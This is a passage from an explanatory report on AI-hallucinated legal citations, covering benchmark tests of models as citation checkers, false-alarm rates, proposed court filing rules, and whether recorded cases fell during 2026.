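The perfect scores for non-existent citations probably overstate the models' ability. The researchers invented these citations using names of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas a chatbot usually names a real series. Pincite scores were low partly because about a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

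In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 used its own search software and was much more selective. Its precision was 76.1%, but recall was only 62.8%. It found 93.5% of the non-existent citations and 66.4% of the misrepresentations.

### Newer models with the text in front of them

Verma avoided the problem of missing data by giving models the cited decision, or just the cited page, and asking whether it supported the passage. Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The citations came from real court opinions and briefs, and Verma altered some by substituting an unrelated case or changing only the page.

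The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, often because they accepted a page that only discussed the same subject. GPT-5.4 did better with extended reasoning but still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but also caught the fewest wrong pages. Instructing models to check the cited page helped them catch more errors but also led to more false alarms.

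Some of these errors were debatable. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's assumed answers 84% to 88% of the time. Neither Verma nor the Princeton team tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

### How false alarms multiply

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton benchmark are false, but the share in ordinary briefs is probably much lower. With the same error rates, a checker would therefore probably raise more false alarms per citation in ordinary briefs, because only sound citations can trigger them.

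In 1,000 citations from the benchmark, about 246 would be false. GPT-5 would find 208 of them but, at 41% precision, would also wrongly flag about 300 of the 754 sound citations, or 40%. The estimate is rough because it treats each flagged passage as one citation.

If only 2% of 1,000 citations were false, there would be 20 false citations and 980 sound ones. At the same rates, the checker would correctly flag 17 of the false citations and wrongly flag about 390 of the sound ones. The table applies this calculation to other checkers. The rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 use Verma's results for briefs and assume that all 20 errors are wrong pages.

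| Checker | False citations found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 17 | About 390 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 13 | About 60 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | About 117 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | About 53 | 17% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A lawyer has to read every cited case anyway, so an alarm mainly helps them decide which to read first. A court clerk using GPT-5 would have to investigate about 400 alarms to find 17 bad citations. A self-represented litigant might delete a good case. Missing a bad citation is also dangerous, because a lawyer who gets no alarm may decide not to read the case.

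### Models that can decline to answer

In October 2026, Demir tested a cheap way to reduce wrong answers. The study included four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, so a user can set a minimum probability for accepting an answer.

When Demir removed the correct holding from the list of options, Jev, the most cautious decision model, still chose a wrong one 30.1% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best text-generating model, did so 37.8% of the time. But when the correct holding was present, Jev rejected every option 26.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Gemini.

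Demir cut wrong citations across all items from 18.4% to 9.4% by accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model, pplx-decider, agreed with it. This added only about 1% to the cost, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation could lead to a sanction and a review takes a few minutes. However, choosing from a list is easier than finding the relevant passage in a full decision, so the error rates may be higher in practice.

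### Why specialist legal tools were no cure

Legal research companies have long had the databases that free checkers lack. Their AI tools retrieve documents before answering, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in a Stanford study published in 2025, which produced the often quoted error rate of 17% to 33%. In an earlier study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries, so retrieval seemed to help. But even at a 17% error rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, if errors were independent.

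Retrieval gives a model real documents, but the model can still pick the wrong one or misdescribe what the court decided. The 2026 test of GPT-5 with keyword search still found some hallucinations, but it did not cover the same commercial products, so it cannot show how much they have improved. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes newer research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

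An existence check and a support check might both miss that last error. To catch it, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. The established citators require a paid subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one.

Specialist tools also still appear in sanctions cases. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Sixth Circuit's earlier statement in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers' duties to verify citations "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

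### Attaching every cited case

A court could also require lawyers to attach a copy of each case they cite, as Ryan Walter proposes in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). The electronic filing system would compare the copies with the citations and reject the filing if any copy were missing. Walter argues that an invented case could never pass because it "would have no text".

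Requiring lawyers to file copies of the rulings they cite may not expose fabrications. In *Mata*, Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce copies, and they filed the text of six invented rulings that ChatGPT had written. To catch this, the filing system would have to compare each copy with an independent database, and a system that can do that can look up the citation without a copy.

Attachments could help more with other errors:

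| Type of error | Would attached copies expose it? |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Usually, unless the filer also submits an invented text |
| Case name mismatch | Yes, if the system compares names as well as numbers |
| Incorrect pincite | Only if the copy has page numbers and someone checks the page |
| Verbatim misquote | Yes, if software searches the copy for the quoted words |
| Content misrepresentation | Not automatically, but the reader has the text at hand |

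Machine checking would help most with quotations. A simple text search could have flagged the fabricated ones in *Noland*. The software would need to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers legitimately use.

A rival proposal would require links instead of copies. The model rule in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) requires every citation in an electronic filing to link to an official source or a reputable database. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, one ethics lawyer objected that AI can also invent web addresses, and that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, which lawyers may not open. Charlotin supports mandatory links because some AI platforms do not provide them by default, according to eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026).

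Software can easily find broken links, but a working link does not prove that a citation is accurate. In *Concord*, the link led to a real article, but the title and authors beside it were wrong.

### Cost and access for people without lawyers

Walter says that filers can obtain the copies without advanced research tools. This is often true, but the federal courts' own records system charges by the page, and commercial services charge up to $100 per search, according to Liu and colleagues. A self-represented litigant may know that a decision exists because an opponent cited it, but be unable to afford a copy. Automatic rejection would then keep out a genuine citation and might make the litigant miss a deadline. In Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), one litigant blamed a lack of access to specialised resources.

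The model rule on links exempts self-represented litigants unless a judge orders otherwise. The exemption avoids the unfairness but greatly limits the rule's effect, because these litigants account for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database.

Several free or cheap tools can help, although each has limits:

| Tool | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| CourtListener's lookup page | Free | Checks one citation at a time |
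| CourtListener's automated service | Free | Requires some programming, and covers only cases |
| Pelaikan, by Charlotin | Three free documents a month | Larger volumes require a paid plan |
| CiteCheck AI | Five free reports, then $25 a month for up to 100 | Covers only cases |
| Mellea-LRC, by Georgia Tech | Free, open-source code | Takes about eight minutes per document |

The details for Pelaikan come from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and those for CiteCheck AI come from LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). Mellea-LRC tries to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim it is cited for. Its developers tested it on 26 real filings that contained false citations, but Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) gives no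 figure for how many it caught.

Better access alone will not make people check. CanLII has nearly complete coverage of Canadian decisions since 2001, yet people still cite invented cases in Canadian courts.

### Checks by the courts themselves

If a court ran the existence check, filers would not need a subscription or technical skill. Courts already use similar technology for other purposes. In Texas, software checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance, according to NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation*. Those standards cover the filing process, not the accuracy of citations.

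At least one company, eCourtDate, sells courts a tool that screens citations. According to its *AI Filing Detection Software*, the tool flags suspected fabrications for staff to review and never rejects a filing automatically. This design is better than Walter's because so many genuine cases are missing from free databases. A court could send the filer a list of the citations it could not find and allow a few days to supply copies. The burden would be much smaller because only those citations would need attachments.

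Some courts already require links to cited material or copies of it. Since 2020, New York's Commercial Division has required links to documents on its own docket, and its judges may also require links to cited decisions and statutes. Judge Wingate's staff in Mississippi now attach printed copies of the cases cited in his draft orders. Neither court appears to have published how many false citations its requirement has caught.

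### Checking the references in reports

Government and consultancy reports mostly cite studies. A study's closest equivalent to a case citation is its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers along with details such as the article's title, authors and journal. Crossref, the main registry for scholarly articles, lets anyone search these records for free. A program can look up each DOI in a report and compare the registered details with the reference.

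The comparison matters as much as it does for court cases. A program that checked only whether the DOI worked would have accepted the reference in Topaz and colleagues' medical test that paired a real study's title with another paper's DOI. Comparing author lists would also have caught the many references with invented co-authors.

References without a DOI, which include many genuine books and government documents, have to be searched for by title. As with court cases, if the search fails, a person should look further, for example by asking the supposed author, as reporters did in Newfoundland and Labrador.

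## Whether the number of cases has fallen

Court rulings about AI-fabricated material seem to have become less frequent during 2026, after increasing since 2023. The main evidence is Charlotin's database, where the clearest drop is in October and November. The smaller decline earlier in the year may appear only because many rulings enter the database late. Nobody has measured how many fabricated citations people file, so the drop in rulings does not necessarily mean that people are filing fewer of them.

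### How fast the list has grown

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It held 87 cases by 18 May, when The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) reported on it, and 149 three weeks later. The later totals in the table come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps, Vaquill and Robert.

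| Period | Growth of the list | Days | Cases added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June to 29 December 2025 | 149 to 712 | 204 | 2.8 |
| 29 December 2025 to 4 June 2026 | 712 to 1,545 | 157 | 5.3 |
| 4 June to 10 October 2026 | 1,545 to 2,184 | 128 | 5.0 |
| 10 October to 23 November 2026 | 2,184 to 2,334 | 44 | 3.4 |

Additions to Charlotin's list levelled off in mid-2026 at five cases a day, or more than 1,800 a year. The number of new rulings may not have levelled off, because Charlotin often adds a ruling months after a court issues it, and a steady rate of additions could hide a fall in new rulings. In October 2026, Demir counted 2,203 entries, of which 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. Only 712 of those 939 were on the list at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin added about 227 older rulings during 2026.

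### Charlotin's figures for 2026

Charlotin gave Robert a count for each quarter of 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Robert does not say whether Charlotin sorted the cases by the date of the ruling or the date he added them, but only the date of the ruling fits the totals. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, close to the 939 in Demir's count. If Charlotin had used the date he added them, the remainder would be about 712.

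Demir wrote that the cases "keep growing", whereas Henderson reported a month later that they had decreased in 2026. Both used the same list, and both statements can be true. Courts issued more rulings on fabricated citations that year than in all earlier years combined, but the number fell each quarter.

The decline in 2026 began from a very high level, and even the lower figure for July to September is well above the average for 2025. About 90% of the 712 decisions listed that December were from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, so roughly 70 were older. If few of the decisions added later were from before 2025, there were about 870 rulings that year, or 2.4 a day.

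Some of the most alarmed descriptions of the trend date from around that peak. In December 2025, Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that the problem "just is metastasizing in size". In spring 2026, the UIC Law Library wrote that the flood "shows no sign of receding", after more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter.

### Comparing quarters fairly

By late November, Charlotin had had almost eight months to find rulings from the first quarter but less than two months to find those from the third. A fair comparison would count each quarter's rulings after the same delay.

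An earlier version of Charlotin's list allows a rough check. At about the end of May 2026, it had 1,522 cases, 228 dated 1 April or later and 1,294 dated earlier. At most about 944 of the earlier cases were from before 2026, so at least about 350 were from the first quarter. Two months after the first quarter ended, its count was therefore between about 350 and its later total of 462. About two months after the third quarter ended, its count was 376. The number of cases may therefore have fallen by almost a fifth between the two quarters, or not at all.

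The drop in the fourth quarter is harder to explain away. About 60 days into the second quarter, the list had 228 rulings from that quarter, or 3.8 a day. By 23 November, 54 days into the fourth quarter, it had 117 from that quarter, or 2.2 a day. Charlotin may have given Robert the figures some time before the article appeared, but even if he had counted the cases two weeks earlier, the rate would have been only 2.9 a day.

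This comparison assumes that Charlotin was finding new rulings as quickly in November as in May. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and any of these could have slowed down. A few weeks of data from one person's list are encouraging, but another two or three quarters of data would be much stronger evidence.

### Are better models the reason?

Charlotin largely credits improved AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". Henderson's shorter report also lists greater awareness of the problem as a reason. Charlotin sells a citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the problem.

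His explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the kind of work that appears in the database. The Princeton tests of case citations only covered models up to late 2025, and the encouraging results for newer models are for Thai statutes. Many people also use free or older models, so improvements in the best models may take time to affect court filings.

The ruling came about eleven months after the filing in *Couvrette* and half a year after it in *Withers*, so many rulings from the autumn of 2026 probably concern documents written in the spring or earlier. The decline so far can therefore have had little to do with Florida's certification rule, which took effect on 15 June, or with any model released over the summer.

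British figures show no decline. Lee's list grew by an average of three entries a week in September and October 2026. In early 2025, Lee expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and admits that this was wrong. A few weeks of growth in such a small list is weak evidence, but better models should help British litigants as much as American ones, so the lack of a visible decline is a reason for caution.

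The downloadable version of Charlotin's database could help separate the possible causes of any fall in cases. If better models were responsible, cases should have fallen among both lawyers and self-represented litigants, and in most countries. If professional discipline were responsible, cases should have fallen mainly among lawyers. If judges had only stopped mentioning minor incidents, warnings should have fallen much more than fines.

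### What the count hides

A false citation enters the database only if a judge writes about it, and judges may do so less often as such citations become routine. This could lower the count substantially because many entries have no serious consequence. Of the fifty rulings that Charlotin listed from 31 March to 8 April 2026, 26 recorded either a warning or no outcome. One was *Staley v. City of Elba*, where an Alabama federal court noted that some of the plaintiff's cases did not exist, then dismissed the claim for other reasons. Without that observation, the result would have been the same but the case would not have been listed, and nobody knows how often judges leave such observations out.

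Many rulings are also hard to find. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that state trial court decisions often never reach a searchable database. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. Such reporting would make the count less dependent on Charlotin's searches but would still miss fabrications that nobody noticed or that led only to a warning.

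Better detection raises the number of recorded cases. Opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and free tools can look up cases in bulk. If courts caught one fabricated citation in ten in 2024 and one in five in 2026, the number of rulings would double without any change in what people filed. Better detection may explain some of the rise up to early 2026. But if detection has continued to improve, fabrications would have recently fallen more than rulings have.

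The errors may also be getting harder to catch. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law", according to AEI. Charlotin's list includes these errors, but someone has to read the cited case to find them. In a batch of fifty rulings from January 2026, Charlotin recorded three that involved only misquotations, misrepresentations or outdated law. In the batch from around the start of April, there were seven. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if models stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones, the count would fall and briefs would still be unreliable.

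A count of rulings also doesn't show how many false citations each filing contains. Macintosh Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for every published Canadian decision that flagged a fictitious case. For January 2024 to 10 March 2026, they found 211 invented cases in 111 decisions, or almost two per decision. A brief with one invented case counts the same as a brief with ten, so the number of affected briefs falls more slowly than the error rate. For example, going from the GPT-5.1 error rate in the Princeton experiment to the best GPT-4o rate would cut errors by 81%, but it would cut the share of twenty-citation briefs with at least one error by only 70%.

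The most important missing figure is the number of filings that people write with AI. Suppose a court receives 10,000 such filings in one year and 4% contain a fabricated citation. If the number of filings doubles the next year and the share falls to 2%, the court will have 400 affected filings to deal with in both years, even though the risk per filing has halved.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The cases he has found are clearly few compared with all litigation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) made the same comparison when the list had 719 entries, and argued that the total would probably still be relatively small if undetected cases were included. But it called the undetected cases the real danger, because a court may rely on them.

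### Lawyers and people without lawyers

The published totals do not show which group accounts for the recent decline. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were already 361 for that year, or 1.3 a day, compared with 0.6 a day in 2025. Vaquill gives no yearly figures for self-represented litigants and does not break 2026 down by quarter.

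Between October 2025 and October 2026, the total number of US cases involving lawyers grew about fivefold, as did the number involving self-represented litigants. Lawyers' share of the total barely changed, from 42% to 40%.

This is weak evidence that professional discipline and training have not had a large effect. If they had, cases involving lawyers should have grown much more slowly than cases involving people who face neither. But the comparison works only if AI use grew at the same rate in both groups. If lawyers adopted AI faster, discipline might have prevented many fabrications without changing lawyers' share of the cases.

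Growth in self-represented filing could also hide an improvement. A chatbot can draft a complaint or an appeal for someone who would otherwise give up, so more people may now bring cases without a lawyer. Even if each of them is more careful than a similar litigant was in 2024, the number of filings with fabricated citations could still rise. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need the number of self-represented filings in the same courts and period, and the share written with AI.

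### What a sound test of a rule would need

A better test would start with filings rather than rulings. A researcher would check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a rule took effect. Court files are permanent records, so the earlier sample can be drawn years later. Whoever resolves doubtful citations should not know which period a filing comes from, since they might look harder for errors in one group.

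The sample has to be fairly large because most filings probably contain no fabricated citation. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of filings needed from each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of filings with a fabricated citation before and after the rule. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the rule cut the share from 2% to 1%, the researcher would need about 2,300 filings from each period.

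A before-and-after comparison would still not separate the effect of the rule from that of better models. Researchers could address this by taking the same samples from a similar court without the rule and checking whether fabrications fell further where the rule applied. If the share in the second court stayed at 2%, this design would need about 5,400 filings from each court in each period, or 21,500 in all. With ten citations per filing, software would have to look up 215,000 citations. At the failure rate that Liu and colleagues found in CourtListener, about 21,500 genuine citations would need a further search, mostly in Westlaw or Lexis. A court system or a legal publisher could afford this more easily than a lone academic.

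The Tenth Circuit's new rule offers a good opportunity to test whether such a rule reduces the number of cases, because the other federal appeals courts can serve as a comparison. The earlier sample should predate 18 September 2026, when the court published its draft rule, because some lawyers may have started checking their citations as soon as they heard about it.

Standing orders by individual judges could provide an even better comparison. Many federal trial courts assign cases to judges at random, and in some of them one judge requires a statement about AI while another does not. The two judges should then receive similar cases from similar lawyers. But lawyers who appear before both may follow the stricter judge's requirements in all their cases, which would make the order look less effective than it is.

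Any of these studies should check whether every cited source exists and whether a sample of the real ones support the claims they are cited for. Otherwise a rule that led people to replace invented cases with irrelevant ones would look like a success.

### The nearest thing to such a study

The closest large study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. It found that non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and it conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. These were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI help.

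This design does not rely on complaints about references, and papers from before language models show how many searches for a reference can be expected to fail because of ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues' set of old appeal briefs could provide the same baseline for courts. The audit does not isolate the effect of any particular rule, but it found that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of the false references.

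Nobody knows what share of the fabricated citations in court filings judges and opposing parties catch. A similar audit of those filings would measure that share and show how likely a lawyer who cites an invented case is to face any penalty.
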